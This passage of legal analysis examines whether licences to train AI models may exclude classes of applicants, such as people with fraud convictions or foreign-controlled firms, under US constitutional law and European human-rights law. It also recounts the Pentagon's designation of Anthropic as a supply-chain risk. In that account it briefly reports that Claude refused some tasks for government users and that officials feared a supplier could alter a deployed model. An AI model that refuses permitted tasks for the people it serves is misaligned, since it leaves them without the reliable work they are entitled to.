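Suppose a court did decide that a training licence restrains speech. It would then look at the licensing procedure, for which the main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without asking. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the scheme lacked safeguards against censorship. Together with the rule in the parade-permit case that *Bruen* quoted, *Freedman* gives four requirements:

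- The official must apply definite standards.
- The official must decide within a short, specified time.
- A refused applicant must have prompt access to a court.
- The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove that it is unprotected.

The encryption rules in *Bernstein* clearly failed the first three, so the panel did not have to consider the fourth.

In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990) the Court considered licences for sex shops and adult cinemas. Dallas had no effective deadline for deciding applications, because inspections could delay them indefinitely. Six justices agreed that the scheme needed a time limit and prompt judicial review. Three of them thought the city did not have to go to court itself, partly because it was only checking each applicant's general qualifications, which Justice O'Connor called "a ministerial action that is not presumptively invalid".

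That phrase describes class screening almost exactly. Dallas had an excluded class too, since people with certain convictions, and their spouses, could not get a licence for a set number of years. The Court did not decide whether that exclusion was constitutional, because no challenger had shown that it affected them. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Court went further and held that ordinary court procedures are usually fast enough when an adult-business licence depends on reasonably objective criteria unrelated to content.

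*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) relaxes the requirements again for content-neutral rules. The park authority had granted some of the applicants' permits for rallies to legalise marijuana and refused others. The Court held unanimously that *Freedman*'s procedures do not apply to a content-neutral permit scheme for a public park if its standards are clear enough for a court to review. One listed ground for refusal was that the applicant had damaged park property and not paid for it.

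A flat exclusion of anyone convicted of fraud fares well under all of these cases. An official can look up a conviction quickly, a judge can quickly review the decision, and neither needs to know what the model will say. An activity licence is harder to defend. If an examiner must decide whether a model would give dangerous answers, the standard is harder to define and the decision depends on content. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so it would raise these questions at a stage where the developer's speech claim is fairly strong.

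I doubt that *Thomas* fully covers the founder, though. Someone refused a permit for Saturday can usually ask for Sunday or another park, and can pay for the damaged lawn. A rule that bars one person from ever speaking in a certain way is not really about time, place or manner.

### Banning a speaker instead of a kind of speech

A ban on a kind of speech applies to everyone and looks like censorship. Sunstein calls a ban viewpoint-based if it suppresses one side of an argument. Content-based rules restrict a subject and normally face strict scrutiny, while content-neutral rules restrict neither subjects nor viewpoints. The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* (2025) argues that many limits on AI use are content-based. A rule that bars convicted fraudsters from training AI models is much less open to that objection, because it applies whatever they want their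 models to say.

A licensing exclusion completely silences the excluded developers within its scope, and the Supreme Court distrusts laws that let some people speak and not others. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which concerned corporate spending on elections, the Court explained this distrust mainly on the ground that a choice of speakers can conceal a choice of messages. An AI law that excluded companies owned by newspapers would raise that suspicion. An exclusion for fraud would raise it only if the definition seemed written to target a particular critic of the government. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), which concerned foreign control, the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

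Convicted people keep their right to speak. North Carolina made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networking sites that children could join. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Court assumed the law was content-neutral but still struck it down, because it barred the whole class from one of the main places where people now exchange views. The state could have punished narrower conduct, such as using a site to contact a child.

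The founder would cite *Packingham* first. The government would reply that she has lost much less than the sex offenders in that case, because she can still use every AI model on the market, publish her opinions and train smaller models. That is a good answer, but it does not explain why the authority could not review her file. With only 40 applicants, individual review would burden less speech at little expense, and under *McCullen* the government would have to show that such review would not work. The imprecision that *Beazer* excused could then defeat the exclusion, at least if the exclusion had no waiver or time limit.

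An older case closely resembles hers. Christopher Lowe was an investment adviser with convictions for offences that included taking a client's money. The Securities and Exchange Commission revoked his registration and then tried to stop him from publishing investment newsletters. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled for him because it read the statute as not covering impersonal newsletters. Justice White and two colleagues thought the statute did cover them and would have held the ban unconstitutional. In White's view, a government may license someone who manages a particular client's affairs, but it may not use professional licensing to stop a person from addressing the public.

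A chatbot is hard to place on either side of that line. Its developer offers the same model to millions of strangers, as a newsletter publisher does, but each user then gets advice about her own circumstances, as an adviser's client would.

Some exclusions could survive even strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court let Congress forbid Americans to teach peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that any particular lesson would lead to an attack, but it did have evidence about how such groups use support. A legislature that simply assumed that people with old fraud convictions build dangerous models would have no comparable evidence.

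### Screening everyone to keep out one class

The clearest recent approval of screening in a speech case is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas requires a commercial website to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with a government ID or certain transaction records. A trade association for the pornography industry objected that the law made adults identify themselves before viewing material they had a right to see.

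The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Thomas reasoned that a state's power to keep such material from children includes the power to ask for proof of age. He considered the burden on adults incidental, so he applied intermediate scrutiny, which the law survived. Justice Kagan, in dissent, thought the law restricted adults' access to speech based on the speech's content. She would have applied strict scrutiny and asked whether Texas could protect children equally well while interfering less with adults' access.

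*Paxton* would help the government defend the screening required for an AI licence. If Texas may require adults to prove their age before viewing sexual material online, a developer with a clean record could hardly object to disclosing its owners. But Texas could exclude children because they had no right to the material. The decision does not establish that a government may exclude people who do have a right to speak, and *Packingham* suggests that the founder is one of them. *Paxton* therefore resembles the Maryland handgun ruling, which approved screening without examining whether the listed classes could validly be excluded.

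Texas was also checking age, which is easy to prove and is itself the reason for the exclusion. A conviction is just as easy to prove, but it matters only as evidence of something else.

### xAI and the questions on the form

A licence application also requires the developer to make statements, and the First Amendment limits compelled speech too. The main test for AI so far is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the result may depend on which of three standards applies. Strict scrutiny is the default. Commercial speech, such as information that helps customers compare products, gets intermediate scrutiny. An even more lenient test, from *Zauderer*, applies to some purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

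On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case against it continued. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He was inclined to see them as factual, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He said it was too early to tell whether the law required more than necessary, and warned that xAI might still win. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit was pending in late June.

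The ruling concerned what xAI must write on its website, so it did not decide whether training a model is speech. Its reasoning still bears on the design of a licence. A class-screening form requires plain facts, such as the names of a company's owners and the dates of their convictions, so a developer that accepted the list of exclusions would have very little to object to in the form. An activity licence also requires the developer's own judgment of how dangerous its model could become. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a Ninth Circuit decision that blocked a California law requiring online services to give their opinion on risks to children. Requiring a developer to assess catastrophic risk could invite a similar challenge, though advice about engineering hazards is further from censorship than advice about harmful content.

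### Right-to-compute laws

Some state legislators have tried to protect training without waiting for the courts. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 covers the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. Any government restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", a standard equivalent to strict scrutiny. A developer does not have to show that its computing expresses anything, so the Act avoids the dispute over whether code is speech.

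The American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of mostly conservative state legislators, adopted a similar model bill. New Hampshire legislators proposed a right-to-compute constitutional amendment in 2025, and Ohio legislators introduced a right-to-compute bill.

If a Montana agency excluded everyone with a fraud conviction from large training runs, a founder convicted ten years ago could use the state's Right to Compute Act to demand proof that the exclusion was necessary. The Act would help the state by counting "addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public" among the compelling interests. But the state would still have to explain why a ten-year-old conviction called for a complete ban when an audit of her accounts would be enough.

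None of this would help her against a federal licensing requirement. Under the Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Montana can limit its own officials, but it cannot permit its residents to commit a federal crime. The Act also protects computing only for lawful purposes, and a federal ban would make the unlicensed training run unlawful. The Act does not restrain California or Texas either, where a developer might have its chips.

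Even within Montana, a later legislature could expressly override the Act with a licensing law. An amendment to a state constitution would be harder for state legislators to override, but it would have no more effect on Congress than the Act does.

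## Exclusion for foreign control, and exclusion by name

The founder with the ten-year-old fraud conviction needs at least half a billion dollars for a training run, and a foreign investor might supply it. If a foreign state's investment fund took 30 percent of her company, a licensing law could exclude the company because of that stake as well as her conviction. Courts rarely object when Congress defines an excluded class by foreign ownership. They are more suspicious of a law or order that singles out one company, or the members of one political party, because it may amount to punishment without a trial.

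### Reactors and radio stations

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from licensing a reactor if the commission "knows or has reason to believe" that a foreign person, company or government owns, controls or dominates the applicant. The commission does not have to find that the foreign party would misuse the reactor. The same section bars the commission from licensing any applicant if it thinks the licence would endanger national security or public health and safety. An applicant therefore has to pass both a class rule and an individual assessment.

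Foreign control can be as debatable as an individual's dangerousness, even though it looks like a simple fact. The Act does not say what percentage of shares amounts to control. In 2012 a licensing board ruled against a proposed reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because EDF, the French state utility, owned all of the applicant. In a South Texas project, the Japanese company Toshiba held only about 10 percent of the developer but had become its main source of money. The commission's staff concluded in 2013 that Toshiba controlled the project, and a licensing board decided the opposite the next year.

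In 2024 the ADVANCE Act lifted the ownership bar for reactor applicants from India and from most members of the OECD, a group of mainly wealthy democracies. The commission must still find that the particular licence would not endanger security or safety, so EDF would now get the individual assessment that the old law made pointless. Chinese and Russian owners remain in the excluded class.

The Communications Act of 1934 limits foreign ownership by percentage. No foreign government may hold a radio licence, and foreigners may own at most 20 percent of a company that holds a broadcasting licence. If they invest through an American parent company, they may own up to 25 percent of the parent. Above that level, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may refuse the licence only if it finds that refusal serves the public interest. In 2017 the FCC let an Australian couple own all of a group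 of American radio stations. Under a similar AI law, a 30 percent foreign stake held directly in the founder's company would disqualify it, but the same stake in a parent company would only lead to a review.

A company can leave this kind of class by selling shares, and a person can leave it by changing nationality, but the founder cannot undo her conviction in the same way. Rupert Murdoch became an American citizen in 1985 so that he could buy television stations.

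A foreign-owned company can still dispute the facts. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a company owned by two Chinese nationals had bought wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government should first have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply. But a written reply can be enough. In 2022, the same court upheld the FCC's decision to revoke China Telecom's permission to carry calls in the United States, even though the company had not had a live hearing.

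### Who may classify people by nationality

The constitutional limits on a nationality rule depend heavily on who made it. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Supreme Court unanimously let Congress deny some Medicare benefits to non-citizens unless they were permanent residents who had lived in the country for at least five years. The Court reasoned that such choices depend on foreign relations and changing circumstances, which judges are badly placed to assess. In *Moving Phones Partnership v. FCC* (1993), the D.C. Circuit applied similarly lenient review to the Communications Act and upheld the rejection of mobile phone licence applications from partnerships with foreign partners.

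States get much less deference. *Graham v. Richardson* (1971) applied strict scrutiny to state laws that denied welfare to non-citizens. *In re Griffiths* (1973) held that Connecticut could not stop a Dutch woman from taking its bar examination, because the state had not shown that only citizens could be trusted to practise law. The Court relaxes this test for jobs that involve governing, such as police work and public school teaching, but running a software company is not such a job. Appeals courts disagree about people on temporary visas. The Fifth Circuit let Louisiana keep them out of legal practice, but the Second Circuit stopped New York from refusing them pharmacists' licences.

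A state law excluding foreign-owned AI developers could also conflict with federal foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business in Burma, because Congress had chosen a different set of sanctions and left the President to adjust them.

Even within the federal government, an exclusion's validity can depend on who imposes it. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, decided the same day as *Diaz*, the Court struck down a Civil Service Commission rule that kept non-citizens out of most federal jobs. The government offered foreign policy reasons for the rule, but the commission was not responsible for foreign policy, and neither Congress nor the President had required the rule. President Ford then imposed much the same exclusion by executive order, and lower courts upheld it. An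 AI authority that wanted to exclude foreign owners would be on far safer legal ground if Congress put the exclusion in the statute.

### TikTok

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted an ownership rule even though speech was at stake. About 170 million Americans used TikTok, a video app ultimately owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In 2024 Congress made it unlawful for app stores and hosting companies to serve apps controlled by a "foreign adversary", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, unless the owner sold them. A stake of at least 20 percent counted as control.

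The statute could exclude a company in two ways. It named ByteDance and TikTok, so excluding them required no further finding. For any other large app, the President had to determine, after public notice and a report to Congress, that the company presented a significant threat to national security. TikTok objected that it alone was denied that procedure.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law had to satisfy the First Amendment. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's reason for the law did not depend on what people said on TikTok. The app collected users' locations, contacts and other personal details, and Chinese law could require ByteDance to hand them over. The government feared that China would use the data to track federal employees, blackmail people or spy on companies. The government also worried that China would secretly influence what users saw, but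 the Court did not rely on that reason, which is harder to separate from the content of speech.

TikTok replied that China had better ways to get such information. The government did not have to prove that China had ever used TikTok to take it, because the justices held that Congress could act on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence about what China might do. They gave weight to the government's judgment because the question concerned national security and future conduct. Requiring proof of past misuse would also have forced Congress to wait until the data had been stolen and could not be recovered.

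The same argument applies to model weights, which a thief can also copy. An AI statute could exclude companies that China controls by citing the value of the weights and China's legal power to demand them, without showing that any developer had handed them over. The inference is much weaker for a Norwegian pension fund that owns 30 percent of the founder's company. The inference also depends on a government's power over a company, so *TikTok* does little to justify predictions about a person with a fraud conviction.

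The Court accepted the special treatment of TikTok because of the app's size, the data it collects and its exposure to Chinese control. It warned that a law aimed at another speaker would need its own analysis. The President delayed enforcement several times. In January 2026, new investors took over most of the American business, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the statutory limit.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

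The United States already partly controls who may train large models. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips they could not import by renting them in data centres outside China. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

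This requirement applies because of the nationality of the data centre's customers, whatever their models can do. The rule requires a licence instead of banning the supply, so officials can still approve particular cases. But the Chinese developer has little chance of challenging a refusal, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American data centre could sue, though its claim would mostly be about lost business.

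The rule may slow Chinese developers rather than stop them. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Refusal would then prevent only part of the harm in the earlier formula, and its value would depend on the value of the delay.

### Bills of attainder

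A bill of attainder is a law that declares an identifiable person or group guilty and punishes them without a trial. English parliaments used such bills to execute political enemies. The Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing them, and the Supreme Court has long treated exclusion from an occupation as a possible punishment. In 1867 it struck down a Missouri law that stopped a Catholic priest from preaching because he would not swear that he had never sympathised with the Confederacy.

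Two trade union cases show how this rule applies to class screening. George De Veau, an officer of a dockworkers' union on Staten Island, had pleaded guilty to attempted grand larceny in 1920. To drive gangsters off the waterfront, New York passed a law in 1953 that barred anyone from collecting dues for a dockworkers' union if any of its officers had a felony conviction and had not obtained a pardon or a certificate of good conduct. The union suspended De Veau.

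The Supreme Court upheld the law in *De Veau v. Braisted* (1960). In the lead opinion, Justice Frankfurter asked whether the legislature wanted to punish a person for past conduct, or whether the exclusion was "a relevant incident to a regulation of a present situation". New York had evidence that criminals were running the docks. The law also implied no guilt on De Veau's part beyond what a court had already decided in 1920.

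Archie Brown was a San Francisco dockworker and an open member of the Communist Party. Congress had made it a crime to serve as a union officer while a member of the party or within five years of leaving it. The law's stated purpose was to prevent political strikes. Brown's fellow workers elected him to their local's executive board, and a jury then convicted him under the law. The prosecution had not tried to show that he had ever called or planned a political strike.

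The Court struck down the law by five votes to four in *United States v. Brown* (1965). Chief Justice Warren wrote that Congress may bar people who have done certain things, or have certain characteristics, and leave courts to decide who those people are. In this law, Congress itself had decided that Communists were the people likely to call political strikes. Warren contrasted it with an earlier law that kept officers of securities firms off the boards of banks. Congress had based that law on the premise that a conflict of interest would tempt anybody, without judging the character of the people it excluded.

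Justice White, dissenting, thought this distinction artificial. He argued that every class rule treats a visible fact as a sign of hidden danger, and that legislatures have no other way to write laws. He was right about the logic, since a conviction is also only a sign of what someone may do. A better reason to treat the cases differently is that a court had already tried De Veau for larceny, while nobody had tried Brown for planning a political strike. Party membership was also lawful, and Congress had strong political reasons to dislike Communists whatever their conduct in unions.

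Two years later, in *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Court relied on the First Amendment instead. The government had prosecuted Eugene Robel, a machinist at a Seattle shipyard, for being a Communist employed at a defence facility. The Court held that the ban violated his freedom of association because it covered passive members as well as active ones, and every job at a facility rather than only the sensitive ones. Congress could still have written a narrower law against spies and saboteurs. A law that excluded AI developers for belonging to a movement or campaign group would therefore risk being struck down, even if some members wanted to sabotage AI systems.

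The founder's exclusion looks much more like *De Veau*. De Veau's conviction was about 40 years old when he lost, so the founder's ten clean years would not defeat her exclusion. However, a certificate of good conduct from New York could have lifted De Veau's exclusion, and a flat exclusion would give the founder no such option.

### Kaspersky and Huawei

Naming a company does not by itself make a law a bill of attainder. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a law that put former President Nixon's papers in government custody, and called him "a legitimate class of one". (The phrase is unrelated to the class-of-one claim under equal protection.) To be a bill of attainder, a law must also punish. Courts consider whether the burden resembles historical punishments, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether the legislative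 record shows an intent to punish.

In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, and Congress feared that the Russian government could exploit that access, with or without the company's help. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit assumed that the attainder ban protects companies but held that Congress was protecting government computers, not punishing Kaspersky. The company's federal sales had been tiny, and it could still sell to everyone else.

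Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, lost a similar case in a Texas federal court in 2020. Congress had barred agencies from buying its equipment and from contracting with companies that relied on it. The judge reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to federal contracts and that Huawei could still do business with private American customers.

Both decisions relied on how much business the companies kept. Denying a training licence would be different, because a developer without one could not legally train a frontier model for anybody. A statute that denied one to a named American company would resemble the old exclusions from occupations far more closely, and Congress would need a much better justification than wanting to choose its own suppliers.

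### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Courts generally apply the ban on bills of attainder only to legislatures, so a company excluded by an official must usually argue that the exclusion violates free speech or due process, or exceeds the official's statutory powers. Anthropic has made these arguments since the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk in March 2026.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. It then asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days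 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts.

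The statutes define the risk differently. Section 3252 of title 10 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Judge Rita Lin in California held on August 27 that a company that openly insists on contract terms does not fit that description. Section 4713 of title 41 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one on September 25 that this includes training a model to refuse certain tasks. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", because the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

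Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the majority's reading could cover any software company that can push updates or cut off customers who haven't paid. The majority had a serious practical concern, though. The department wanted assurance that a defence system built on Claude would work when an officer needed it, and Claude had already refused some tasks for government users, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government, but thinks Lin gave too little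 weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

#### Retaliation

Anthropic says the government punished it for its public criticism, and Lin agreed. The department wrote in its memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had praised Claude and given the company a top secret clearance during the two years that the two restrictions had been in place. On March 4, after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

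The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this. In the passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces, Judge Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had kept buying from it. Officials went on negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and they acted only when he rejected the contract term.

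The timing fits both accounts, since Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a public criticism and a contractual refusal. The breadth of the government's response favours Anthropic in the California case. A disagreement about a military contract does not explain why the government would forbid contractors to use Claude for unrelated private work, a ban it conceded no statute authorised. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the department's supply chain, and the contractual refusal explains that exclusion much better.

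#### Process

Lin also held that the government had violated due process by acting before Anthropic could respond. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies". That court held that officials must first notify a listed company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it answer in writing, unless there is a real need for speed.

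The case against Anthropic might well have changed if the two sides had exchanged evidence earlier. The memorandum warned that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic then produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government shifted to the concern that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivery, and argued in its appeal brief that judges should defer most to predictions about national security. Anthropic replied that this was a designation "in search of a justification", as quoted in Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*.

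The D.C. Circuit held that the department had needed to act quickly and that a chance to contest the exclusion afterwards was enough. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the court also treated gaps in the statutory procedure as harmless because an earlier response would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning is weak because it protects a company least when the official has already made up his mind. The claim of urgency is stronger but hard to reconcile with the 180 days the department gave itself to remove Claude, unless the urgent need was to keep it out of new systems.

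Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September decision, the latest ruling, lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

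Even if that decision survives, it would not justify refusing Anthropic a training licence. Katsas reasoned that the First Amendment did not oblige the department to continue a contract it thought dangerous. The department was acting as a customer, whereas a licensing authority that refused a licence would stop the company from serving anyone.

### A class or a judgment on one company

Anthropic's designation was an individual exclusion rather than class screening, although the statute defines a category of risk. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and said the difference was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic. If nearly every supplier fits a definition and the Secretary excludes only one, the exclusion rests on his judgment of that company.

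Governments sometimes have to judge a single company, and may lawfully do so, but they then lose their best justification for denying it a hearing. In *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe*, a man on the sex offender register had no right to a hearing to prove he was not dangerous, because his listing depended only on his conviction. When an official excludes a company because he distrusts it, the decision depends largely on the company's conduct and intentions, so the company should be able to give evidence about them.

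Membership in a real class depends on a fact that is true whether or not an official dislikes the applicant, and that someone who has never heard of the applicant can check. The legislature's reason for the exclusion must also apply to everyone who shares that fact, including companies that do not exist yet. The number of current members matters less. If Congress barred any developer whose chief executive had a fraud conviction, and the founder were the only such executive in the industry, the rule would still apply to the next one. If it barred developers whose chief executives had pleaded guilty to overstating a software company's revenue in 2016, it would in effect be excluding her by name.

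## Automatic exclusion under European and British law

The founder with the ten-year-old fraud conviction would have a better legal case if she moved her company to Dublin or London. Unless she could invoke a special right, an American court would ask only whether excluding people like her was rational. European and British courts usually require the government to show that an exclusion is proportionate, meaning that it burdens people no more than its purpose justifies. Governments can still pass that test, and some have done so with rules that gave excluded people no chance to prove they were harmless.

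Two European courts have developed most of the law. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, including Britain. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets the law of the European Union, which Britain left in 2020.

### Proportionality

Britain's Supreme Court divided the test into four questions in *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury* (2013), and the European courts ask much the same ones in varying words:

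- Legitimate aim: is the government's purpose important enough to justify limiting a right?
- Suitability: does the measure help to achieve that purpose?
- Necessity: could a less intrusive measure have achieved it without an unacceptable compromise?
- Fair balance: do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected?

A flat exclusion for fraud would easily pass the first two, because an AI authority relies on what developers report. The founder would focus on necessity and argue that an outside auditor or a review of her file would protect the public just as well.

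Individual review is less intrusive than exclusion but may be slightly less safe. In the earlier worked example, an examiner who was right 80 percent of the time and reviewed the 500 members of the class would clear 376 harmless people but also 6 dangerous ones. The government can therefore argue that review is not an equal substitute, and the case then depends on fair balance. If a dangerous licence holder does 50 times as much harm as a harmless one does good, review produces 376 units of benefit and 300 of harm, which makes the flat exclusion hard to defend. If the ratio is 1,000, the harm rises to 6,000 units and the exclusion is easy to defend.

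Judges rarely have figures like these. Instead, they give governments some leeway, which the Strasbourg court calls a "margin of appreciation". They allow more leeway for measures to protect national security than for restrictions on political debate.

### An accountant and two former KGB officers

Iakovos Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, refused on religious grounds to wear a Greek army uniform. A military court convicted him in 1983, and he spent two years and a day in prison. In 1988 he came second out of 60 candidates in an examination to fill 12 chartered accountant posts. The profession's board refused to appoint him because Greek law excluded anyone with a felony conviction. The government argued that the exclusion had to be absolute and that officials could not inquire into the reasons for a conviction.

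In *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Thlimmenos. A state usually discriminates by treating similar people differently, but the judges held that it also discriminates when it treats people in significantly different situations the same without good reason. Greece could exclude some offenders from accountancy, but refusing to wear a military uniform out of religious conviction did not imply dishonesty, and Thlimmenos had already served his sentence. The statute gave the accountancy board no choice, so the judges faulted the legislature for failing to include suitable exceptions.

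The ruling helps the founder less than it seems to, because it required Greece to narrow the class but did not entitle everyone with a conviction to a hearing. A crime such as fraud can still disqualify an accountant. The judges also noted that the Convention does not guarantee a free choice of profession, so a person excluded for an ordinary crime would not normally have a discrimination claim. Thlimmenos had one because his crime consisted of following his religion.

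Lithuania's exclusion of former KGB officers reached much further into private business. A law that took effect in 1999 kept them out of the civil service and, until 2009, out of many private jobs, including banking, legal practice, teaching, telecommunications and security work. The law exempted officers who had worked only on criminal investigations, and it gave others three months to ask a presidential commission for relief. Two of the former officers who lost their posts were Juozas Sidabras, who had left the KGB in 1986 and become a tax inspector, and Kęstutis Džiautas, who had left in 1990 and become a prosecutor, and who said he had received a decoration for his work.

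In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the Strasbourg court held that such a broad ban on private employment affected the men's private lives, which the Convention does protect. It accepted that Lithuania was pursuing national security after decades of Soviet rule. But a state may demand loyalty from its officials that it cannot demand from a bank's employees, and the law did not limit the exclusion to tasks in which disloyalty would matter. The law had also come into force almost a decade after independence.

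The two men complained mainly that nobody had examined whether they were disloyal. The judges expressly declined to decide that point, and held that the list of forbidden jobs was too long even if both men had been disloyal. A training licence would be less open to this objection, because it would exclude the founder from one activity and leave her free to work almost anywhere else.

### When a legislature may rely on a general rule

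Latvia successfully defended a rule very close to pure class screening. In January 1991 the Latvian branch of the Soviet Communist Party took part in a failed coup. A 1995 law barred from parliament anyone who had "actively participated" in the party after the date of the coup. Tatjana Ždanoka had done so, though nobody prosecuted her for it.

In *Ždanoka v. Latvia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Ždanoka's exclusion. It held that if a statutory class is proportionate and non-discriminatory as a whole, national courts need only check whether a person belongs to it. Latvia therefore did not have to reassess what danger she posed. The result is harsher than in *United States v. Brown*, where the US Supreme Court struck down the exclusion of Communists from union office.

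Several features of the Latvian case limit its use elsewhere. The judges apply a looser standard to the right to stand for election than to rights such as free speech. The excluded class did not cover people who had been members only in name, and Ždanoka could dispute in court whether she had been active. The judges also told Latvia to keep the exclusion under constant review and bring it to an early end. Two years later, in *Ādamsons v. Latvia*, they ruled against Latvia for applying a similar bar on former KGB officers to a man who had served in the KGB's border guard and later became the independent country's interior minister.

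Latvia kept the rule that excluded Ždanoka, but in 2018 its Constitutional Court read it as covering only people who "still continue to endanger" the state. This turned a class exclusion into something much nearer to a finding of individual dangerousness. Officials excluded her again, citing her support for Russia's annexation of Crimea. She complained that judges had no power to add a test about her present conduct, but the European Court of Human Rights upheld her exclusion in *Ždanoka v. Latvia (No. 2)* (2024).

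The main authority for general rules is *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013). An animal rights group wanted to broadcast a television advertisement about the treatment of primates. To stop wealthy groups from buying influence, British law banned all paid political advertising on television and radio, including advertising by small campaigning organisations. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight.

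The majority held that a state may adopt a general rule even if it produces hard cases, and that a legislature may do so to avoid the uncertainty, litigation, delay and accusations of bias that case-by-case decisions can bring. The stronger the general case for a rule, the less its effect on one applicant counts. The judges asked whether Parliament had struck an acceptable balance, not whether Britain could have chosen a milder rule, and they gave great weight to how carefully Parliament had struck it. Expert committees had examined the ban and its compatibility with the Convention, Parliament had passed it without a dissenting vote, and two British courts had then reviewed it in detail.

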